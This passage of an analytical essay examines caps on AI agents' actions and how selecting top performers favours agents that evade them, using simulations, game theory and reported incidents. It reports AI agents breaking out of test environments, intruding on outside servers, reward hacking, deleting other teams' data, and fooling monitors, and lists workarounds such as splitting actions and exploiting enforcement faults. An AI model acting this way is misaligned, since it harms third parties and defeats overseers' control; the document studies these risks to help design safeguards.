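Blocked work and lost time may be worth accepting if a cap reduces harm, but a cap can also cause these losses without reducing harm. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes SWARM, a simulation in which honest, opportunistic and deceptive agents deal with one another. "Toxicity" is the average chance that an accepted deal is harmful, and "welfare" is the agents' total payoff.

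In the headline comparison, welfare was 40.2 percent lower under strict governance (108.50, down from 181.38), while toxicity was the same at 0.300. The strict rules included a 10 percent tax on deals, random audits of a quarter of them, and a freeze on any agent whose running toxicity exceeded 0.35. This is weak evidence against strict control because the two groups of agents were different. The strictly governed group had an extra opportunist and an openly adversarial agent, its deals could do more harm, and its payoffs were different. The rules may have helped by keeping toxicity from rising in this worse group.

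Aiersilan and Savitt also changed one rule at a time within the strict setting, which gives a fairer comparison. Removing the tax raised welfare to 136.15 and slightly lowered toxicity. Doubling or abolishing the audits hardly changed toxicity. That isn't surprising, because the agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't respond to a tax or a penalty by behaving better.

The freeze is the closest of these rules to a cap, since a frozen agent can't act:

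| Toxicity that triggers a freeze | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 146.99 |

Lowering the trigger from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 0.027 and welfare by about a quarter. Lowering it again to 0.20 raised toxicity and reduced welfare further, so the tightest limit wasn't the best one, as in the ordering model.

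In another scenario, Aiersilan and Savitt scripted some agents to stay just below the level at which the system would act against them. Welfare rose to 354.80, the highest of any scenario, but toxicity also rose, to 0.353. Because the behaviour was scripted, the result shows its effect but not that agents would discover it themselves. A capable agent that works for a score may well discover it, and selection by results would then favour that behaviour.

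A designer should expect agents to operate at the cap, so a cap that is safe only if they stay well below it is too loose. In the ordering model, the agent is exactly at the cap on 40 percent of days, and the choice of the best cap already takes this into account.

The simulation is a poor guide to how much useful work a cap would lose with capable agents, which can respond to rules in both good and bad ways. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the harm they caused and let the standard for accepting deals adapt. Toxicity was 34 percent lower and welfare 137 percent higher than with a fixed standard.

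### Widening a cap with experience

An owner who doesn't know an agent's bias can start with a tight cap and loosen it as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing something similar with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne medicine. The state normally requires a licensed person to write a prescription. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Utah's Office of AI Policy, the office can work with the relevant regulator to adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period.

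HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the limits change during the pilot, which began on 5 October 2026:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month. (Some reports say weekly.)

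The system can choose from only eight creams and gels at every stage, even as the state loosens its control over when the system can act alone. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* notes that the agreement excludes pills, severe acne and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which keeps the harm from an early mistake low.

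The number of patients at each stage determines which faults the reviews can find. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and physicians recognise every error they see, they have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one error among the first 100 patients and a 92 percent chance among the first 500. Once they check only a tenth of prescriptions, they will see about one error for every 2,000 prescriptions the system writes. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could have revealed rarer faults.

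Nolla must report harm to patients within 24 hours and must also report how often physicians agree with the AI. The agreement rate would be more useful if the company also reported the direction of the disagreements. A system that prescribes too readily could have the same rate as one that is too cautious, but a tighter cap would correct only the first system's bias. In the ordering model, learning that an agent's bias is 0.1 rather than 0.2 would justify raising the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.9.

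Experience can also justify a tighter cap. Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. After the state's medical licensing board objected, Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list. Two newer pilots, one for refilling prescriptions and one for pelvic floor therapy, need written approval before they can reduce human oversight, so the decision depends on a regulator's judgment of the results as well as the number of patients.

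The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own. He doubts it can meet the standards that apply to doctors. The pilot is too new to have settled this, and even a clean record would cover only mild to moderate acne and a few low-risk medicines.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that earned it. If Nolla later tested nine new versions and kept the one that issued the most prescriptions, that version would probably prescribe more readily than the old one, so the state should return to reviewing every prescription before it goes out.

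## How agents get around caps, and which agents are then chosen

A cap changes which agent wins only if agents can't get the same result some other way. The five main workarounds are shifting effort to something uncapped, splitting an activity into pieces that each stay under the limit, combining steps that the operator permits separately, acting through other agents or people, and exploiting a fault in the software that enforces the cap.

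Most of these workarounds don't require any intention to evade. An agent that tries many things and repeats whatever raises its score can find a way around a limit without treating the limit as a rule. Its written reasoning may not show whether it meant to evade the limit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), quoted in MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found that the model gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of cheating episodes, which suggests that models often see an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An operator who can't tell what an agent intended can still change the cap so that the workaround fails.

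### Shifting effort to something uncapped

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of shift in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Limiting one task can also shift effort, because it leaves the employee more time for the others.

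Suppose a trading agent divides its working hours between persuading rivals to keep prices high ($x$ hours) and bargaining with invented quotes ($y$ hours). An hour of the first brings in \$12 and an hour of the second \$9. Each extra hour costs more than the last, and time spent on one activity makes the other more expensive. The agent's gain from misconduct is

$$d = 12x + 9y - \frac{x^2 + xy + y^2}{2}.$$

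Setting both derivatives to zero gives $x + y/2 = 12$ and $y + x/2 = 9$, so the agent spends 10 hours on rivals and 4 on false quotes. If a cap holds $x$ below 10, the agent can adjust only $y$, and it chooses $y = 9 - x/2$.

| Limit on time with rivals | Hours with rivals | Hours of false quotes | Gain from misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | $78.00 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 7 | $64.50 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 9 | $40.50 |

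The ban more than doubles the hours the agent spends on false quotes, but it cuts the agent's gain from misconduct by almost half. The gain can't rise, because the agent could have chosen nine hours of false quotes before the ban and preferred something else. So even a cap that shifts agents from one kind of misconduct to another weakens selection for misconduct. But the harm to outsiders can still go up. If an hour of false quotes does more than twice as much damage as an hour of cartel talk, the public was better off without the ban.

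The direction of the shift depends on how the activities are related. If friendly contact with rivals also made the false quotes more convincing, a cap on contact would reduce the false quotes too. If the uncapped activity is honest selling, the shift is what the owner wanted.

The agent in this example need not intend to evade the cap, since it does the best it can with what remains. The owner can respond by capping the two activities together, or by both blocking messages to rivals and replacing free-text bargaining with a structured quote tool. Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that when some important tasks are hard to measure, it can be better to pay less for the measured ones. For an owner choosing agents, this would mean giving profit less weight.

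PropensityBench, the test in which a safe tool keeps failing, gives some indirect evidence of such shifts, because a blocked tool and a broken one look much alike to an agent. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool in 2.2 percent of scenarios without pressure, but in 40.3 percent under the greatest pressure when the tool also had an innocuous name. The test didn't compare agents with and without a cap, but it suggests that an agent whose usual method fails may switch to whichever remaining method looks least forbidden.

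### Splitting and combining permitted actions

An agent limited to $200 per order can still buy $1,000 of soda by placing five orders. It may not be trying to evade the limit, since an honest agent with empty shelves would also try a smaller order after the system refused a large one.

Under American law, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit commits a crime only if the purpose is to avoid the report. A prosecutor has to prove that purpose. Enforcing a cap with a running total requires no proof of intent, because five orders of $200 count as $1,000 whatever the reason for them. As with spending budgets, the total has to cover all the owner's agents and suppliers together.

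Combining is harder to count, because the steps are of different kinds and each is harmless by itself. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to measure how much an agent's permissions span. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual files. The "blast radius" of two permitted actions $a$ and $b$ is

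$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. Each step down the tree divides the result by four. (This $d$ has nothing to do with the gain from misconduct.)

In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write audit evidence in the compliance department and read legal holds (orders to preserve documents) in the legal department. Only the company as a whole contains both departments, so $D = 0$. With $F = 1.75$, the blast radius is 0.875, well above the example's limit of 0.5 per agent. A reviewer who approved each permission separately could have missed this.

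The owner can respond by giving the two permissions to different agents, or by checking a whole sequence of actions before any of it takes effect. Dividing the permissions works only if the two agents can't combine them again.

### Acting through other agents or people

Suppose a shop owner lets one agent edit the list of approved suppliers and another pay anyone on the list. Neither agent alone can pay a stranger, but together they can pay anyone.

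Parisel looks for such combinations by drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the pair's permissions are far enough apart to matter. An agent's *effective autonomy* is then everything that it or any agent it can reach is allowed to do:

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} \mathcal{A}(V),$$

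where $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions permitted to agent $V$, and $U$ counts as reachable from itself.

In another part of the worked example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding on a release. The first agent can then use whatever the second releases, so it can influence its own approval. Parisel calls this decision manipulation. Taken alone, the two agents' permissions have blast radii of about 0.05 and 0.22, both below the limit of 0.5, so the problem appears only when the two are examined together. Parisel also flags an agent that can approve access for another agent it influences, and chains of agents that connect parts of a company meant to stay separate.

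To meet Parisel's standard, a company has to limit each agent's own permissions and its effective autonomy, explicitly approve every arrow, and remove all the flagged combinations. The calculation for fifty agents with 40 permissions each requires about 3.9 million comparisons, which a laptop can manage easily.

However, the results can be only as accurate as the map of the company, and Parisel reports no test on a real company. An arrow shows only that influence is possible. The method ignores timing and assigns no distance between reading a file and deleting it. In a company where most agents share files and messages, it could flag so many pairs that nobody reviews them properly.

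Agents can also start to pool their abilities without planning to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work alone left files on a shared system for supplying software packages. This contact often began when an agent left a note for itself. Other agents noticed the notes, realised they could reply, and turned the system into a message board. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from other training in which agents were meant to collaborate.

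An agent can also get around a cap by asking a person to act for it, as Shavit and colleagues anticipated in their example of an agent that emails someone to get an action done. A cap on the agent's own tools doesn't prevent this, but a cap on the resource can. A bank that rejects transfers above $300 from the shop's account will do so whether the request comes from the agent, a second agent or a helpful employee.

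### Faults in the enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke out of their test environment. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released. The agents exploited flaws in shared systems to reach the internet, then entered servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of these servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

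This kind of workaround is usually closer to intentional, because the agent has to act on the barrier directly. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but still weighed it against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused over running unauthorised code, and a third then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Ordinary optimisation also contributed, because agents with no legitimate way to succeed put their effort into illegitimate ones, much as the trading agent moved from cartels to false quotes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An accepted way to report that a task seems impossible might have removed much of the agents' incentive to get around the barriers.

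OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a system failure in early July didn't know how significant this was. They closed one known route and rebuilt the system, then resumed testing. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but by 8 July the agents had a message board and internet access again. Repairing a fault that agents have already used does little if they can find the next one within days.

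Anthropic's case differs because the cap was missing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the model had internet access by design (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In the most extensive attack Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

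The first search had missed some transcripts. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a seventh run, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning described the targets as simulated. It now concludes that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

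A barrier that has been broken needs a second one that doesn't share its weaknesses. OpenAI's test environments all depended on a package system that had internet access, so a failure in that system affected many agents at once. Checking before each run that the forbidden action fails can catch a missing barrier. Such a check could have shown Knight Capital that its position limit wasn't connected to its order software.

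### What the cheating rates count

Several groups now publish figures for how often models cheat, but each counts something different. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. According to Faisal, its cheating test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and each model tries every variant five times. Under this test, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary. One agent that had to free up shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

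GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent each, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order among the best models is uncertain, but they clearly cheated less often than the worst.

Even a low rate of cheating can add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan argues agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day and that the rate should be very close to zero. At a rate of 0.8 percent per opportunity, an agent that met 100 independent opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

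Rates on Thaman's benchmark were lower, from 0 to 13.9 percent across 13 models, and varied with how developers had trained the models. The benchmark's tasks offer shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or working out an answer from stray information. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the July test, counts an action as cheating if it falls outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. An AI monitor labels the runs and may miss some cheating, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds. Anthropic's assessment uses a much harder situation, a simulated exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in about 80 percent of those runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

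None of these figures measures how likely an agent is to get around a particular cap, because some of the cheating breaks no cap and an attempt may fail. A low score on one measure is also weak evidence about other kinds of aggression. Opus 5.5, for example, did well on Gray Swan's test but invented supplier prices in Vending-Bench.

### Why the winner is the likeliest evader

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On one set of tasks, its researchers first inspected the runs with unusually high scores, because successful cheating raises the score. A principal who keeps the best performer chooses one of these same runs, usually without inspecting it.

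Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a candidate gets around the cap, and suppose that a candidate that does so always beats one that doesn't. Each candidate stays within the cap with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If the $N$ candidates are independent, they all stay within it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. In every other case at least one has got around it, and the winner is an evader. So

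$$P(\text{the winner evaded the cap}) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent, the same risk given earlier for agents facing an unreliable guard. A principal who picked one of the same candidates at random would get an evader 1 percent of the time.

| Candidates | 1% of candidates evade | 0.1% evade | 0.01% evade |
|---|---|---|---|
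| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk below 5 percent with 100 candidates, the cap would have to stop all but about one candidate in 2,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a cap is that good would take nearly 6,000 trials without a failure. Few owners will run that many, so those who test many agents usually can't know that the cap is strong enough.

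### Candidates that share a model

A hundred agents built on one model are not independent, because if the model can't find the workaround, probably none will. Suppose the probability of evasion, $p$, varies from one model to another, with average $\varepsilon$. The chance that the winner evaded is then $1 - E[(1-p)^N]$. Because $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of $p$, this chance is never higher than in the independent case.

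In the extreme case, either all 100 agents can evade the cap or none can, and the risk falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. With five different models and 20 identical agents on each, the risk is 4.9 percent. A real group is somewhere between independent and identical agents, since copies of one model still try different things. But when evasion happens, a whole group evades at once, and there may be no compliant agent left to choose.

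Communication creates another kind of dependence, with worse results. Suppose 100 agents search independently and then share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did. The chance that at least one finds a workaround is still 63 percent, but afterwards every agent has it. An operator running many agents therefore has a reason to block contact between them even if they don't compete with each other.

### Evasion that gains little

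The formula also wrongly assumes that evasion always wins. OpenAI's agents gained nothing from their effort. Most had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but kept going for days because they thought the scoring also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the scoring did not do. METR also found far more cheating when it read every run on the affected tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

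Suppose only one of 100 equally skilled agents evades the cap, and luck spreads their scores in a normal distribution. If evasion gains nothing, the evader has a 1 percent chance of scoring highest. That chance rises to about 3 percent if evasion adds half a standard deviation to its score, 8 percent if it adds one, 32 percent if it adds two, and 68 percent if it adds three. An advantage as small as what Claude Opus 5 saved by not paying refunds would raise the chance only to about 1.2 percent.

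Small gains matter much more when selection repeats. If evaders start as 1 percent of a population and each leaves 10 percent more copies per round than each of the other agents, they make up 54 percent after 50 rounds and more than 99 percent after 100. Training can have the same effect. During one of OpenAI's training runs, agents probed their surroundings for hidden files and system settings more and more often, and the training reinforced this. But the biased reasoning Anthropic found in its own training runs didn't become more common as training went on.

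### Disqualifying the evaders that get caught

If a check catches each evader with probability $\delta$ and the principal disqualifies those caught, only a share $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ of candidates get past both the cap and the check. With 100 candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, catching 80 percent of evaders cuts the risk that at least one gets through from 63 to 18 percent, and catching 95 percent cuts it to about 5 percent.

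The principal can inspect the top scorer first, move to the next if that one cheated, and stop at the first that passes. This gives the same winner as checking all 100 agents, usually after only two or three inspections. However, it leaves failed attempts to cheat undiscovered, and the principal could have learned something about the agents from those too. Someone also has to read the runs carefully, because METR's methods for finding suspicious ones raised many false alarms.

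URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of a later METR report, says that 16 percent of successful runs on hard tasks involved cheating.

Checks also change which evaders survive. Suppose nine in ten evaders are careless and the check catches 99 percent of them, while one in ten is subtle and the check catches only 10 percent of those. The check catches 90 percent of evaders overall, and the risk falls to about 9 percent, but 91 percent of the remaining evaders are subtle. A principal that still ends up with an evader will therefore probably have one that is hard to detect, even though the check hasn't made any agent more deceptive.

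Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor against its incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but one that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they cheat no more often.

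### When a leaky cap is better than none

Suppose 30 percent of candidates are aggressive without a cap, only 1 percent can get around the cap, and an aggressive candidate always beats one that isn't. The cap makes an aggressive winner less likely, but an agent that can get around it may do more harm than an ordinary aggressive one. If it does $k$ times as much harm, the cap still reduces expected harm as long as $k$ is less than the probability of an aggressive winner without the cap divided by the probability with it.

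| Candidates | Aggressive winner without a cap | Aggressive winner with the leaky cap | Cap reduces harm if $k$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

An owner who compares ten agents should therefore keep even a leaky cap, unless an agent that evades it would do about ten times as much harm. With 1,000 candidates, the same cap hardly changes the chance that the winner is aggressive. Its main effect is to make the winner an agent that can get around caps.

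How much harm an agent does by evading the cap matters as much as how often agents evade it. An agent that splits its orders and spends $600 instead of $500 has evaded the cap, but it does less harm than an agent with no limit, so $k$ is below 1 and the cap is worth having with any number of candidates. An agent that shifts its effort also tends to gain less than it did before. Enforcement faults are more dangerous because a single one can let an agent take every forbidden action while all the other candidates remain bound.

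A leaky cap mainly selects for evasion when getting around it brings a large gain, the owner compares many varied candidates or trains over many rounds, and nobody examines the winner. An owner in that position can test fewer agents or give the score less weight. When a check catches an evader, disqualifying only that agent leaves the same gap open for the next candidate. It is safer to stop the comparison, repair the cap and rerun all the candidates, because others may have used the gap without being caught.

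## Caps on one side and caps on everyone

An agent that gets around a cap competes against agents that the cap still binds. The same imbalance arises when one firm caps its agent and its competitor doesn't.

### Capping only one seller

The two sellers from before have a profit margin of one minus their combined output. Without caps, each principal picks an agent with a bias of 0.2 towards output and earns 0.08. Capping both agents' output at 1/4 raises each principal's profit to 0.125, but customers pay higher prices.

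If only the first seller is capped at 1/4, the second seller no longer gains from a biased agent, because it would have to produce more than 1/2 to push the first seller's output lower. Its best choice is an unbiased agent, which produces (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. The margin is then also 3/8, so the capped seller earns 0.094 and the uncapped one 0.141. The uncapped agent earns 50 percent more, so anyone comparing results will prefer it, even if the two agents are identical.

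| | Second seller capped | Second seller uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| First seller capped | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.094, 0.141 |
| First seller uncapped | 0.141, 0.094 | 0.080, 0.080 |

The first number in each cell is the first seller's profit. Each seller does best when only the other has a cap, and both do worst when neither has one. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A seller that is certain its rival will refuse a cap earns more by accepting one (0.094 rather than 0.080), so each has a reason to refuse first and make the refusal believable. If they decide at the same time, in one equilibrium each refuses 53 percent of the time, so both refuse 28 percent of the time.

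The capped seller earns 0.094 only if the rival replaces its biased agent. If the rival keeps that agent, the rival produces 0.475 and earns 0.131, and the capped seller earns 0.069. Until the rival switches, the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by refusing the cap whatever the other does. A principal that judges a cap by its first few months may therefore abandon it before it raises profit.

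### Giving up moves in turn

Both sellers would accept a common cap if they could adopt it at the same moment and trust it to last. Otherwise, whoever goes first is exposed. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, study players who take turns to give up moves permanently before they play. One of their examples adds a third move, "Painful", to the prisoner's dilemma. In this table, the row player's payoff comes first:

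| | Cooperate | Defect | Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 each | 0 and 4 | 0.1 and 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 and 0 | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| **Painful** | 0 and 0.1 | 0.5 each | 0 each |

Defect is each player's best move whatever the other does, so without disarmament both defect and get 1. They can do better in three steps:

1. The row player gives up Defect. The column player would still defect, and the row player's best answer is now Painful. If they played at this point, each would get 0.5.
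2. The column player gives up Defect as well, because stopping here would bring only 0.5.
3. Cooperate is now the best remaining move for both, and each gets 3.

The row player accepts a position worth 0.5, down from 1, because it can see that the column player will want to continue. This works because the option to play Painful, which the row player never uses, stops the column player from profiting by staying armed.

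The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such move. If the row player gives up Defect, it can only cooperate, and the column player gets 4 by defecting instead of 3 by disarming too. The row player expects this, so it keeps Defect.

Deng and Conitzer get around this by having the players limit how often they can defect. Let $p$ be the highest probability with which a player may defect, and $q$ the other player's limit. Both will defect as often as they can, so the first player's expected payoff works out as

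$$u(p,q) = 3 + p - 3q.$$

A player's own limit costs it little, while the other's limit is worth three times as much to it. Suppose they take turns to halve their limits:

| Limits on defecting | First player's payoff if they stop here | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50%, 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 25%, 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 25%, 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

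If they carry on, both payoffs approach 3, which is more than either could get by stopping at any row. This depends on the size of each step. If the first player had started by cutting its limit to 20 percent, the second could have got 3.4 by stopping at once.

If the players knew which step was last, the scheme would fail. The player due to take that step would refuse, so the other would refuse the step before it, and so on back to the start. Deng and Conitzer therefore have the players toss a weighted coin after every step to decide whether disarmament ends there, so neither knows in advance which step will be the last. Halving works as long as the chance of ending after each step is no more than one in three.

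Gradual limits can provably reach any feasible pair of payoffs above what each player could guarantee alone. Complete disarmament isn't always best. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 12 instead of 4, both players would do better stopping at limits of 50 percent, where each gets 4, than cooperating fully, where each gets 3.

A limit on the probability of an action is hard to enforce directly, but Deng and Conitzer note that the probability can also represent a quantity, such as the share of a player's resources that goes into the action. Rate limits and spending budgets on AI agents are similar to limits on such a quantity. Two firms could take turns cutting their agents' hourly limits, each checking the other's last cut before making its own.

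### Giving up tools

A government that scraps a missile gives up every plan that needed it, and an operator who removes an agent's email tool rules out thousands of possible messages. In *Disarmament Games with Resources*, Deng and Conitzer (2018) adapt their model to this kind of disarmament, where removing one resource rules out every action that depends on it.

In their first example, each player has two resources. Using $x$ gives its owner 1 and takes 2 from the other player. Using $y$ gives its owner nothing and takes 2 from the other player. Without disarmament, both use $x$ and each ends up with −1. To reach 0 each, the first player gives up $x$, the second gives up both resources, and the first then gives up $y$. If the second player refuses to give up its resources, the first can use $y$ without lowering its own payoff, which leaves the second with at most −1. The order matters because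 a player that gives up its last deterrent too early cannot respond to a refusal.

If each player has only $x$, neither will give it up entirely, but they can again take turns cutting it by half. After the first player's cut, the payoffs would be −1.5 and 0. After the second player's, they would be −0.5 each, and further cuts can bring both payoffs as close to 0 as the players like. With exact halving, the second player is only just willing to continue, so a slightly slower schedule is safer.

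Taking resources away can't force anyone to use a resource that hurts its owner. For the same reason, a cap could not make vending-machine agents pay the refunds they withheld.

Deng and Conitzer leave two complications for later work. Players may not see clearly what the other has given up, and they may re-arm. Both are serious for software. A destroyed missile is expensive to replace, but an administrator can restore an agent's permission in seconds, perhaps without the competitor noticing. A firm that relies on a rival's cap therefore needs continuing evidence that the cap is in place.

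### Improvements that are safe for every principal

Even with reliable caps, two principals may disagree about whether a common cap would help them. In the game of Chicken above, a seller that thinks it will be the only one without a cap expects a payoff of 0.141, so a common cap that gives each seller 0.125 looks like a loss. Its rival may also think it will be the only one without a cap, but they cannot both be right.

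In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that avoid this argument. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes a delegated game so that every principal ends up at least as well off as without the change, however the agents would have played. The principals don't need to predict the original outcome.

In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each delegates the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it:

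| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An army is always worth having, so both commissions raise one. That leaves the top left quarter of the table, which is another game of Chicken, where the commissions go to war if both make demands.

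Banning armies for both countries is not a safe improvement. Without armies, two demands do no harm, so both commissions make them and each country gets 1. A country whose commission would have won the desert without the ban would have got 2, so it is worse off and has a reason to reject the ban.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second instruction to the ban on armies. The countries also tell their commissions to treat two unarmed demands as if the result were −3 each. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the game with armies, so they should make the same choices. If one demands and the other yields, the countries still get 2 and 0. If both demand, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. In the equilibrium where each commission demands a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in 16 with armies, and the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

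The instruction has to be conditional on the other country giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. That is a much harsher penalty than the sellers faced for a one-sided cap.

This approach relies on both a cap and a change in what the agents want. A principal may find it hard to prove to outsiders that its agent has the new goal. *Surrogate goals* are a related idea, in which an agent reacts to a threat against something harmless as it would to a real threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes several ways to give language models such goals and reports what its authors believe are the first experiments in this area.

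### Which bans qualify

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, ask when a ban is enough by itself. They first remove every move that is always worse than some other move, both from the original game and from the game with the ban, and repeat this until no such moves remain. The ban is a safe improvement if what is left passes either of two tests:

- The two games have the same structure, apart from the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Each outcome under the ban is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart, and at least one is better for somebody.
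- Every outcome left under the ban is at least as good for everyone as every outcome left in the original game, and at least one original outcome is worse for somebody than anything left under the ban.

A one-sided ban can pass both tests. In a simple game from Oesterheld and Conitzer, which they later extend to two robots sharing a resource, one player is tempted to exploit the other, so the other protects itself and the players get payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first player rules out the tempting move, the other can drop its protection and both get 4, so the ban passes the second test.

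Sauerberg and Oesterheld's own example passes the first. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in a contract with Bob, so Bob insists on a simple contract that leaves them both less flexibility. If Alice publicly gives up loopholes, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. They still have to bargain over the terms, but each one's payoff rises by exactly 1 however the bargaining ends. A firm might benefit similarly if its sales agent couldn't alter a contract after sending it, and customers knew this and stopped paying lawyers to check every version.

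For the two sellers, the common cap of 1/4 passes the second test, because it replaces 0.08 each with 0.125 each. So does the one-sided cap, which replaces 0.08 each with 0.094 and 0.141, provided the uncapped seller switches to its best agent. A cap can therefore benefit both principals and still make the capped agent look like the weaker performer. (Neither test counts the customers' losses.)

Finding a suitable ban can take a long time. If an agent has 40 possible moves, its principal could ban about 1.1 trillion combinations of them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether any such ban is a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as games grow. Even checking one proposed ban is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. The search is much easier if the principal bans at most two moves, which leaves 820 combinations.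 A designer who already has a particular cap in mind, such as blocking messages between rivals, doesn't need to search.

### Agreements that go beyond bans

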